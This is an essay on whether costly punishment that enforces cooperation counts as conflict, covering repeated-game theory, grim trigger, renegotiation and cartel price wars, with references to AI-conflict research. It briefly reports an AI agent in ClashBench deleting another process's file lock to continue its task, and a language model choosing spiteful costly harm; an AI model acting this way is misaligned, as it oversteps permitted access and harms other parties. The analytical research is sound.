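# Whether costly harm that enforces cooperation counts as conflict

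## What conflict, punishment and spite mean

Suppose two people make an agreement and one of them breaks it. The other then gives up 1 dollar to make the person who broke it lose 3 dollars, which nobody receives. Whether this is conflict depends on the definition. If conflict means harming someone at a cost to oneself, it clearly is. If conflict means an outcome that every party would trade for some other outcome, the answer depends on how the loss affects later behaviour and on what else the two people could have done.

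The example has a parallel in *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways for groups of AI agents to arrive at their own rules. One of its test environments is a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. An agent can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. *Internal vs. External* calls this costly punishment and describes it as the standard device for sustaining cooperation in experimental economics. An act that fits one definition of conflict almost perfectly is therefore also, in a large literature, a way to keep the peace. The act also looks the same whether the person who pays the dollar wants the other to keep agreements in future or simply wants the other to suffer.

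### Some game theory

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number for how much a player gets from an outcome, and a strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that could come up. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) lists its four payoffs: the temptation for defecting against a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

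| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Calling the third payoff "punishment" is misleading, because a player who gets 1 may not have provoked anybody. Elsewhere below, "punishment" means harm that one party makes conditional on another's earlier act, whatever the motive.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off, and the efficient outcomes make up the Pareto frontier. Every outcome is on the frontier except mutual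 defection, which gives each player 1 when mutual cooperation would give each 3.

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can react to each other's earlier moves. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) = 30 today, while mutual defection forever, at 1 per round, is worth 10. Behaviour on the path of play is what happens when all the players follow their strategies, and behaviour off the path is what would happen if someone did not. A threat can therefore influence what players do even if it is never carried out. One example is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. Such a threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came.

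### Conflict as an outcome everyone would trade away

The welfare-loss definition comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when technical research could lower the risk of conflict between such systems in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. In the second post in the same series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines "costly conflict" as ex post inefficiency, meaning that there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one that occurs.

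"Ex post" means judged by what actually happened. Suppose country A attacks country B because it believes B will probably give in without much of a fight. The attack may be a sensible gamble at the time, but if B fights back, the war leaves both worse off than some settlement would have. Clifton gives three main answers to the old question of why rational parties would ever fight. They may have private information that they have reasons not to disclose, they may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or they may miscoordinate, for instance by committing themselves to incompatible demands.

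Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on groups of interacting AI systems. They define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' aims partly overlap and partly clash. This includes war, lawsuits, the exhaustion of a shared fishery and a race to the bottom on legislation. They acknowledge that the word often has a narrower meaning. Clifton's definition is slightly stricter because it requires an alternative that every party prefers, while an outcome is already off the frontier if one party could gain without anyone losing. The difference rarely matters, but from here on "welfare-loss definition" refers to the stricter version.

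This definition differs from the ordinary meaning of conflict. It counts mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as conflict even if neither player bears the other any ill will. If one player cooperates and gets 0 while the other takes 5, the definition does not count that as conflict, because any change that helped the victim would hurt the exploiter. Clifton also concedes that inefficiency does not distinguish the worst conflicts from milder ones, since two parties who lose a little through clumsy bargaining and two who destroy each other have both reached an inefficient outcome.

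Suppose the 1-dollar punishment is available in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds, without discounting. In the first round B breaks an agreement to cooperate, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. A then pays 1 to make B lose 3. If this brings B back into line and both cooperate for the next nine rounds, earning 3 each per round, A ends with 26 and B with 29. If B would otherwise have kept defecting and A would have stopped cooperating, each would have earned 1 per round from then on, leaving A with 9 and B with 14. Under these assumptions, the punishment makes both players better off, including B, who was punished.

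A third possibility, however, is that A lets the matter go and both cooperate for nine rounds anyway. That gives A 27 and B 32, which both prefer to what happened. The punishment is inefficient, and therefore conflict, if this counts as an available alternative, but not if the only alternatives that count are ones the players would really have followed. Clifton's usage suggests the first reading, because he treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a classic case of costly conflict even though the players cannot bind themselves to the outcome they both prefer and so cannot reach it. On that reading, a punishment that someone carries out is usually conflict, but a threat that keeps everyone cooperating without being carried out is not. Much of the disagreement about enforcement (harm, or the threat of it, as a means to change what others do) is about which alternatives count as available.

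### Conflict as costly harm

The costly-harm definition looks at a single act. Write π for a player's material payoff, and compare the act with restraint while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Player i's act is conflict with player j if

π_i(act) < π_i(restraint) and π_j(act) < π_j(restraint).

For the broken agreement the two differences are −1 and −3, so the act qualifies.

The definition works only if payoffs are material and immediate. If π_i included later gains, A's punishment in the ten-round example would yield a profit of 17 and would not be costly. If it included the satisfaction A gets from B's loss, hardly any voluntary harm would be costly, because people generally do what they prefer. The definition also needs a baseline. Paying to destroy someone's money is easy to compare with doing nothing, but when the harm consists of withdrawing help, it is less obvious what counts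 as restraint.

No known AI source defines conflict in exactly this way, but several definitions of conflict come close, and the same definition appears under other names. *Internal vs. External* defines punishment in almost the same words, as an agent voluntarily bearing a cost to reduce another's payoff. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, describe a system that builds games to draw out particular behaviours from language models, including sabotage, which they define as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective. Their definition does not require the saboteur to lose anything. Since players are instructed to win, much of the sabotage in such games presumably benefits the saboteur.

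*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models that treat conflict as a contest in which each party spends resources on arms to raise its chance of winning. In the simplest version, a party's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. If each side has one unit, each wins half the time; if A goes up to three, A wins three quarters of the time. With a prize worth 12 and arms that cost 1 a unit, A spends 2 on the build-up and gains 3 in expectation, while B loses 3. The build-up is adversarial, but it leaves A ahead by 1, so it fails the costly-harm test. If the prize is worth only 4, the same build-up gains A only 1, so it passes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also point out that arms can serve as a deterrent or a bargaining tool without open fighting, so costly preparations can also keep the peace.

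Other writers locate the conflict in the situation that leads to the harm. In *ClashBench* (2026), a test of AI agents working on computers, a conflict exists when an agent's task needs a resource that another task already holds, and the agent's response is interference. One agent, told that another process held a lock on a set of files, interfered by deleting the lock and carrying on. In *Understanding Conflict*, the sociologists Bartos and Wehr also require conflict behaviour. They define conflict as a situation in which actors use such behaviour against each other to attain incompatible goals, to express hostility, or both. This definition covers punishers who want compliance and those who are merely angry, and it does not depend on anyone's net gain or loss.

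### Spite, revenge and punishment as a means

Neither of the two main definitions mentions motive. Spite is a matter of motive entirely, at least as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* uses the word. The Center is a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, among other things. It defines spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions", where terminal means for its own sake. (Biologists define spite by its effects instead, which gives different answers.)

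Because of its last clause, the definition covers not only agents that value harming others in general, but also those that want to harm only members of a certain group, or only those who have wronged them or broken a rule. The Center calls this last disposition retributivism or vengefulness. On this definition it is a conditional kind of spite, even if its targets deserve to be harmed. An agent that punishes the same rule-breakers for instrumental reasons is not spiteful. The Center wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and to do so to deter it, without wishing to harm the offender for its own sake.

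Paying 1 to take 3 doesn't show whether a person is spiteful. When harm can no longer influence anyone's behavior, for instance because the parties will never meet again and nobody else will find out, a punisher who only wants to deter has no reason to pay, but a vengeful one still does. This test is hard to apply because an agent may be mistaken about whether anyone will find out, and the Center lists better tests for spite among the things still missing.

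In *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy in language models, the model Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, saw its opponent make an aggressive move, and then chose an option that lost it four points and lowered the opponent's score. The paper calls this choice spite-driven. That may well be right, but the evidence doesn't seem to establish it, because a player trying to discourage further aggression could have made the same choice at the same moment.

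The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could favour spite because it works as a commitment device. Others give in to an agent's demands more readily if they believe it will bear large losses to hurt them. The agent then wants harm for its own sake, even though it acquired that want because it made the agent's threats effective. Calling its behaviour a means to an end would explain how the spite arose but misdescribe what the agent now wants.

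The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can favour either cooperation or conflict, depending on the context. A punitive agent may make cheating unprofitable for an opportunist, but two punitive agents who each think the other started the dispute can go on punishing each other for a long time. The Foundation is equally wary of agents that always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they invite exploitation and few people would want to deploy them.

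The Cooperative AI Foundation's later *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists spite under an agent's basic motives, sanctioning others in support of norms under its normative behaviour, and imposing costs on exploiters under its strategy. A single act of punishment could be evidence of any of these three traits. The paper does not identify which traits are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other traits and on where it is deployed.

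### Where each definition fails

The costly-harm definition does not take consequences into account. The punishment that left A 17 better off and B 15 better off counts as conflict, just as an unprovoked attack with the same costs does. Anyone trying to minimise conflict in this sense would begin by taking the power to punish away from the people who enforce agreements. The definition also leaves out harm that benefits the person who causes it. Within a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always brings a player more than cooperating would, so mutual defection involves no costly harm by either player, although both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

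The welfare-loss definition has its difficulty with spite. A common way to model spite is to subtract some fraction of the other player's payoff from one's own. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) takes the form from earlier work by Morgan and Steiglitz, with a number β between 0 and 1 for the degree of spite. Let β be 0.5 for A, and let B care only about B's own money:

U_A = π_A − 0.5 π_B.

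If A pays 1 to make B lose 3, A's utility changes by −1 − 0.5 × (−3) = +0.5. If A's only other option is restraint, which would be better for B but worse for A, there is no alternative that both prefer. By the welfare-loss definition, this is not conflict, even though B has done nothing and has lost 3.

Now suppose B can pay A to leave B alone. A transfer of t raises A's payoff by t and lowers B's by t, which raises A's utility by t + 0.5t = 1.5t. A prefers the payment to the harm if 1.5t is more than 0.5, that is, if t is more than 1/3, and B prefers it if t is less than 3. Any payment between 1/3 and 3 is better for both, so the harm is inefficient again and counts as conflict. The classification changed because B can now pay, even though A's act and motives are the same as before.

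If B gives A 1 dollar and A holds back, the outcome is efficient and there is no conflict by this definition, even though B has paid not to be attacked. B must also trust A to keep the bargain, since A would gain another 0.5 by taking the money and doing the harm anyway. If A can't make a believable promise, B may refuse to pay, and A then does the harm.

The range of payments both sides would accept shrinks as A's spite grows. If A's degree of spite β is large enough to make the harm attractive, A needs a payment of more than (3β − 1)/(1 + β) to refrain. That threshold is 1 when β is 1. It would be 2 if β could reach 3, and as β grew further it would approach but never reach 3, the most B would pay. The limit is what Clifton calls pure spite, where an agent behaves as though it were minimising another's utility. Such an agent values B's payment only because B loses the money. No payment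 then suits both sides, so the harm is efficient even with transfers.

Clifton's other extreme is unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Suppose one such agent insists on 70 per cent of a disputed territory and another on 60 per cent. No division satisfies both, so there is no outcome that both prefer to fighting. They behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton thinks both extremes quite unlikely. He worries more about milder versions, which narrow the range of settlements the parties prefer to fighting and so make the ordinary causes of conflict more dangerous. He makes a similar point about a holy site that can't be divided. If no side payment could compensate the loser, a fight over the site is not inefficient for the two sides.

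Clifton and his co-authors saw that defining conflict as inefficiency can leave out spiteful harm, so they used two terms. "Costly conflict" is inefficiency by the agents' own lights. Plain "conflict", in the introduction to the series on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, normally means conflict that is costly "by our lights", meaning by the values of the people worrying about it. This second sense includes the spiteful cases, but it makes the answer depend on whose values are applied. When a spiteful A pays $1 to destroy $3 of B's money, $4 is lost, and an onlooker who minds the loss will mind it whether or not B could have bought A off.

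## Grim trigger, a punishment that is never carried out

In the ten-round example, A had to punish B at a loss to itself before the punishment had any effect. A threat can have the same effect without that loss if B believes it from the start. The simplest such threat is grim trigger, in which a player defects permanently after the other defects once. Some language models play this way. In the usual version, the first defector also keeps defecting, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who will defect whatever happens.

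Suppose two players use grim trigger in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game has no known last round. If they knew which round was last, both would defect in it, since neither could be punished afterward. Both would then defect in the round before, and so on back to the first.

A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

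3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the players defect even though each knows the other will retaliate.

The threat is credible. Against someone who will defect in every round, defecting earns 1 per round and cooperating earns 0, so neither player gains by backing down alone. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone after any possible history, including histories that never occur. The plain game doesn't allow a harsher threat, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the opponent does, and grim trigger already holds the offender to 1. So if δ is below 1/2, no threat can keep two self-interested players cooperating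 in every round.

If δ is above 1/2, neither player defects, so the punishment is never carried out. An observer would see both players cooperate every round, just as two unconditional cooperators would.

### Paying to punish

Defection is an unusual punishment because the punisher loses nothing by it within the round. The punisher gives up future cooperation, worth 2 per round, but the costly-harm definition does not count that loss.

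To make the punishment costly, suppose that after each round a player may give up 1 to take 3 from someone who has just defected. Both players follow the same strategy. They cooperate, and if one defects, the other punishes at once and both go back to cooperating. If the victim fails to punish, both defect forever.

The threat deters only if the punishment takes more from the offender than defecting gains. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, and the punishment takes 3, so the offender ends up 1 worse off. Patience does not matter, because the gain and the loss fall in the same round.

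Patience matters for whether the victim will really pay. Punishing costs 1 now, while failing to punish costs 2 in every round from the next one on. The threat is credible if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the threat of costly harm sustains cooperation that grim trigger cannot. At δ = 0.4, future cooperation is worth about 1.33 more than future defection. That is too little to make a player give up an immediate gain of 2, but enough to make a victim give up 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on the offender, which is enough to deter. A future stake of 1.33 can therefore back an immediate penalty of 3, which is never imposed if the threat works.

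*When Punishment Pays*, a study of punishment in groups, argues instead that punishment is not an issue between two players, since strategies such as tit-for-tat (copying the other's last move) readily produce full cooperation. That is true only if the players are patient. With the payoffs used here, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 and then loses 3 in the next round, so the strategy deters a single defection only if δ is at least 2/3. The paper is right, however, that in a larger group, a player who retaliates by withholding cooperation hurts everyone, including those who cooperated, while a separate punishment can be aimed at the offender.

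### What threats can sustain

Grim trigger is one case of a general result in Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). If a game has a one-round equilibrium, such as mutual defection here, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than that equilibrium by threatening to revert to it forever.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a broader result. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, two sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game makes possible and that give each player more than the worst the other can force on them. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carried out a punishment.

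The theorem also covers unfair outcomes, because the same kind of threat that protects fair cooperation can protect exploitation. Suppose A defects in every other round while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If δ is 0.9, the threat of permanent mutual defection can sustain this arrangement, because B would get only 1 per round after defecting. Neither definition counts the arrangement as conflict, since it is efficient and A's defections are profitable.

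Behaviour in an infinite game is also hard to interpret, because subgame perfection puts almost no restriction on what players might do over a finite stretch of it (Rasmusen 1992). A record of someone accepting a loss to harm others is therefore compatible with self-interest under some set of mutual expectations. An observer cannot infer spite from such a record without knowing what the punisher expected to happen if they didn't punish.

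### Punishing those who fail to punish

In the costly example, A punishes B because A would otherwise lose B's cooperation, so the threat against B depends on a threat against A. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the general problem that punishers must face punishment if they let an offender off, and so must the people who are supposed to punish them, and so on without end.

This regress can break down. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a player can hold an offender to 0 per round only by accepting −2. The punisher suffers more than the offender, so a longer punishment is needed to enforce the first, and a still longer one to enforce the second. Players who discount the future do not care enough about distant rounds for this to go on indefinitely. Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by having the players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and then return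 to cooperation. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that simple punishments can sustain any path that players could sustain with some credible threat. With two players, three plans are enough: one for normal play, one for punishing A and one for punishing B. A's punishment is the same whatever A did, so there is no need, Abreu remarks, to "make the punishment fit the crime." If A tries to escape the punishment, it restarts. The punishments that achieve this result form an optimal penal code, in which each player's punishment is the worst equilibrium for that player.

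Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes punitiveness in AI systems as a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments, and says that researchers must distinguish it from norm enforcement and deterrence. Researchers can't identify a taste for punishment from disproportion alone, because two purely self-interested players might also threaten to end a lifetime of cooperation over one trivial offence. They lose nothing by making a threat severe if they never expect to carry it out.

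A designer can also avoid the regress. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a warehouse where robots from different makers share tools. The designer sets rules, such as returning each tool to its place, but a newcomer programs a robot to save time by ignoring them. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that some of the designer's own robots punish rule-breakers, with this behaviour fixed in advance and known to everyone.

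In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, two rule-followers get 2 each and two rule-breakers get −5 each. When a rule-breaker meets a rule-follower, the breaker gets 10 and the follower gets −10. The punishing robots switch to breaking the rule, so a rule-breaker can get at most −5 against them. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that if the rule-breaker's designer is rational and knows this, no deviation occurs and no robot ever punishes. The threat does not have to be credible in the sense used above, because the punishing robots have no choice about carrying it out.

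### Why not forgive?

Human players do have a choice, and they can talk. Suppose B defects once against grim trigger when δ is 0.9. If both now defect forever, each gets 10, but if they agree to forget the incident, each gets 30. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that they would probably agree. Subgame perfection only rules out backing down alone, and here both players want to back down together. But if B expects forgiveness, B has no reason not to defect. The costly punishment has the same weakness, since A would save 1 and B would save 3 if they skipped it and kept cooperating.

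Clifton has a similar intuition about AI systems. He lists several reasons why rational agents might reach inefficient outcomes. One is that they settle on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one is available, which he thinks is unlikely. Grim trigger's punishment phase is such an equilibrium.

Farrell and Maskin respond with a stricter requirement. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to the way they would have played after some other history. Grim trigger fails this requirement because two players who are punishing each other would both rather play as if nobody had defected. Past play can still determine which of two continuations the players follow when one is better for A and the other for B, but it can't lead them to a continuation that is worse for both.

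Threats can meet this requirement if the punisher gains from the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the offender can do penance by cooperating for a round while the victim defects. If B was the offender, A gets 5 and B gets 0 in that round, and then both return to cooperation. With δ at 0.9, this is worth 5 + 27 = 32 to A, compared with 30 from forgiving at once, so A rejects a proposal to skip the penance. B gets 27 by doing the penance. If B defects again instead, B gets 1 and the penance starts over in the next round, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. B also lost by defecting in the first place, because the defection was worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 and continued cooperation was worth 30.

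One round of penance deters only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. A lottery that sometimes extends the penance lowers the requirement to 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin had claimed in early versions of their work that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it could, with punishments that always benefit the punisher. In a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin agreed that cooperation survives at the same discount factors as before.

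The costly punishment can be repaired in the same way. Suppose that after A gives up 1 to punish B, B cooperates for two rounds while A defects, and that A may fine B again if B refuses. At δ = 0.4 this earns A an extra 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.12, which is more than the 1 A gave up, so A would rather punish than forgive.

This reply works better in some settings than in others. Farrell and Maskin study two firms that share a market and choose how much to produce. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any division of the maximum joint profit that leaves each with something. If they can renegotiate, each must get more than a ninth of that profit. If the firms set prices instead of quantities, each needs almost a third, because it is hard to push a rival's profit down while keeping one's own up.

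Renegotiation rules out cooperation in a variant of stone, paper, scissors in which a tie gives both players nothing. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning, but the only payoffs that survive renegotiation are the 1/3 each that they get by choosing at random. However, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof, if the players are patient enough.

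The dispute sharpens the question of which alternatives count as available. If forgiveness is always available, grim trigger's punishment is conflict by the welfare-loss definition, because both players would prefer to stop. But if everyone expected forgiveness, the cooperation the players hope to return to would collapse. Farrell and Maskin therefore don't reject an equilibrium merely because both players would prefer one that could not itself survive renegotiation.

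Penance avoids the difficulty. The victim gains and the offender loses, so there is no alternative that both prefer. The victim also bears no cost. Penance is a punishment that deters, but it isn't conflict by either definition.

### The act, the strategy and the path

The costly-harm definition applies to an act, while the welfare-loss definition applies to an outcome, which in a repeated game usually means the whole path of play. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as interactions in which parties choose costly inputs that they combine adversarially against one another, so their definition applies to interactions. Some apparent disagreements about enforcement disappear once everyone is classifying the same thing, whether that is an act, an outcome or an interaction.

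Taken as a single act, defecting in reply to a defector counts as conflict only under the welfare-loss definition, because each player gets 1 in that round when each could have got 3. Giving up 1 to take 3 away from the other player is conflict under the costly-harm definition, and also under the welfare-loss definition if forgiveness was available. If forgiving would have ended cooperation, as the strategy in the example prescribes, A is better off punishing, and the punishment is not conflict under the welfare-loss definition.

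Under either threat, both players get 3 per round from the first round, and no alternative would be better for both. If one player switched to unconditional cooperation and the other kept the original strategy, neither player's payoff would change. Judged by these payoffs, neither strategy is conflict. But each strategy also includes a plan for what to do after a defection, even if none ever occurs, and someone who thinks that a readiness to do harm is already conflict will conclude that both are. The disagreement is only about the plan, because nobody does any harm in actual play.

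| What is judged | Welfare-loss definition | Costly-harm definition |
|---|---|---|
| Act: defecting in reply | Conflict | Not conflict |
| Act: paying 1 to take 3 | Conflict if forgiveness was available | Conflict |
| Strategy: grim trigger | Not conflict at the start, but conflict after a defection | Not conflict |
| Strategy: costly punishment | Not conflict at the start; after a defection, depends on whether forgiveness is available | Conflict only if a plan to harm counts |
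| Path: nobody defects | Not conflict | Not conflict |

It would be odd to say that two people who have cooperated for thirty years are in conflict because each would have retaliated against a betrayal. Still, the threat of retaliation may be why they cooperated, and a description of only what they did would leave that out. For preventing harm, what people actually do matters most while the threats work, but their plans to retaliate matter as soon as something goes wrong.

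### When players make mistakes

Suppose each player intends to cooperate but defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. The chance that neither defects in a given round is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance that at least one does is 0.0199. On average the first accidental defection comes in about round 50 (1/0.0199), and under grim trigger it ends cooperation for good. A player who mistook the other's cooperation for defection would set off the same punishment.

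Mistakes do more damage to patient players because they value future payoffs more. With δ at 0.9, mistakes reduce the value of grim trigger from 30 to about 27. With δ at 0.99, they reduce it from 300 to about 167, compared with 100 for defecting from the start. The severity of the punishment did no harm when it was never carried out, but with mistakes the players can expect to suffer it.

Cooperation survives mistakes much better under costly punishment. After a slip, the punishment takes 3 from the offender and a further 1 from the victim, and then both go back to cooperating. Victims must punish even honest mistakes, because otherwise every deliberate defector would claim to have made one. In a round with a single slip, the offender gets 2 after the punishment and the victim gets −1, an average of 0.5 each instead of 3. About 2 per cent of rounds are like this, so the long-run average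 is about 2.95 per player per round. If victims also forget to punish 1 per cent of the time, cooperation still lasts about 5,000 rounds on average.

Under the costly threat, a player gives up some of their own payoff to harm another about once every 50 rounds, and each of those acts is conflict by the costly-harm definition. Grim trigger involves no such acts, but it leaves both players with 1 each per round for the rest of the game, when they could have had almost 3.

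## Price wars in cartels where nobody has cheated

In a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, the members may hurt one another when none of them has broken the agreement, even by accident, and all of them know it. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why self-interested firms might do this.

In the model, several firms sell an identical product, and each decides only how much to produce. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit production to keep the price up, but each would earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. No firm can see what the others produce. They all see the market price, but it also moves with random changes in demand that nobody observes directly, so a low price could come from weak demand or from a firm cheating.

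The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays at or above it, each firm keeps to its restricted output. If the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all switch to the output of the one-round equilibrium. The price war lasts a fixed number of periods, regardless of the market price, and then the firms go back to restricted output.

A firm that produces a little extra sells more today, but it pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. Cooperation holds if the gain from the extra output is no greater than the added risk of a war multiplied by what the war would cost the firm. Green and Porter note that the best arrangement gives up some profit in normal times, because a less ambitious agreement is less tempting to break and needs fewer or shorter wars.

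If cooperation holds, no firm cheats. Each firm knows the others' costs and can work out that cheating would be unprofitable for them, so it attributes a low price to weak demand alone. The firms still respond with a price war. Once it begins, no firm gains by holding back alone. They would all gain by ignoring the low price together, but if firms expected this, overproducing would no longer risk a price war. Each firm would then overproduce in normal times too, and cooperation would collapse.

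The price war enforces cooperation, but it isn't quite punishment in the sense used here, because it depends on a price and not on anything a firm did. Green and Porter argue that the only reason firms in Friedman's model don't carry out their threats is that they can detect any cheating.

### How long a war has to be

Ellison's lecture slides *Dynamic Competition* (2022) give a simpler version with two firms that set prices. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal, but in each period there is a probability p that nobody buys anything. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand failed or its rival undercut it. Both firms charge the monopoly price until one of them sells nothing. They then sell at cost for T periods, earning no profit, and return to the monopoly price.

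Let p be 0.1. A normal spell then lasts 1/p = 10 periods on average, and a war of T periods follows it. The share of time at war is

T/(1/p + T) = pT/(1 + pT).

If T is 5, this is 0.5/1.5, so the firms spend a third of their time at war because of false alarms.

Shorter wars waste less, but they also deter less. Suppose the monopoly profit is 20 per period, or 10 for each firm, and δ is 0.9. Since customers buy in nine periods out of ten, a firm expects 9 in a normal period. If both firms follow the arrangement, it is worth this much to each of them at the start:

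V = 9/(1 − 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.9^T).

A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes almost the whole 20 if customers buy, so its expected payoff is 18. The rival sells nothing, so a price war is certain. Cheating once is therefore worth 18 + 0.9^(T+1) × V.

| Length of war | Share of time at war | Value of following the arrangement | Value of cheating once | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9% | 82.6 | 84.9 | No |
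| 2 periods | 17% | 76.9 | 74.0 | Yes |
| 5 periods | 33% | 65.8 | 52.9 | Yes |
| Forever | 100% in the long run | 47.4 | 18.0 | Yes |

One-period wars would cost the firms least, but they are too short to deter cheating. Two periods are enough, and any longer war loses profit unnecessarily. The permanent war in the last row is grim trigger, which starts at the first false alarm, on average in the tenth period. If the firms could trust each other, they would need no wars, and cooperation would be worth 90 to each.

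The firms can get a little closer to 90 by choosing the length of the price war at random after each alarm. If it lasts one period about 57 per cent of the time and two periods otherwise, cheating only just fails to pay and the arrangement is worth 80. No arrangement that treats the two firms alike and responds only to whether somebody sold nothing can do better. They lose the remaining 10 because neither can see what the other did.

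However, a severe war is not always wasteful. In Green and Porter's own model the price can take any value, so the firms can also choose how low it must fall before they fight. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that some of the best symmetric arrangements use only two levels of output, one for cooperation and one for war. Pearce explains why in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A milder war would have to follow a wider range of prices, which would distinguish cheating from cooperation less reliably, so it is generally better to fight hard after only the prices that most strongly suggest cheating.

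### Which alternatives could the firms have had?

The price war is costly harm when treated as a joint act, because it leaves both firms worse off than continued cooperation would. Neither firm's own pricing is costly harm, however, because a firm loses nothing by selling at cost when its rival is already doing so, just as a player loses nothing by defecting in reply to a defector. A firm that sold below cost to hurt its rival would meet the definition.

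Under the welfare-loss definition, whether a price war is conflict depends on which outcomes count as alternatives. At the start of a two-period war, each firm's future profits are worth 62.3. They would be worth 76.9 if both firms ignored the alarm and returned immediately to the monopoly price. Both would prefer that, and both know that neither has cheated. If every conceivable outcome counts as an alternative, the war is clearly conflict.

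Economists also use a weaker standard, constrained efficiency. An arrangement is constrained efficient if no other arrangement that the parties would actually follow, given what they can observe, would be better for everyone. The firms would not keep cooperating without price wars, because each would undercut the other. By this standard, price wars are not conflict if they are only as long as needed to deter undercutting. Five-period wars still count as conflict, because both firms would do better under an arrangement with two-period wars, which they would also follow.

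This reading justifies the war only if one judges the arrangement as a whole, from the beginning. Once an alarm has sounded, the firms would also follow a plan to return to the monopoly price today and fight after the next alarm, so Farrell and Maskin's objection to grim trigger applies here too. This particular war was therefore unnecessary, although the firms could not have managed without wars altogether. I think whether they could have managed without wars is the better question for judging enforcement, because a threat does not deter cheating if the firms waive it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

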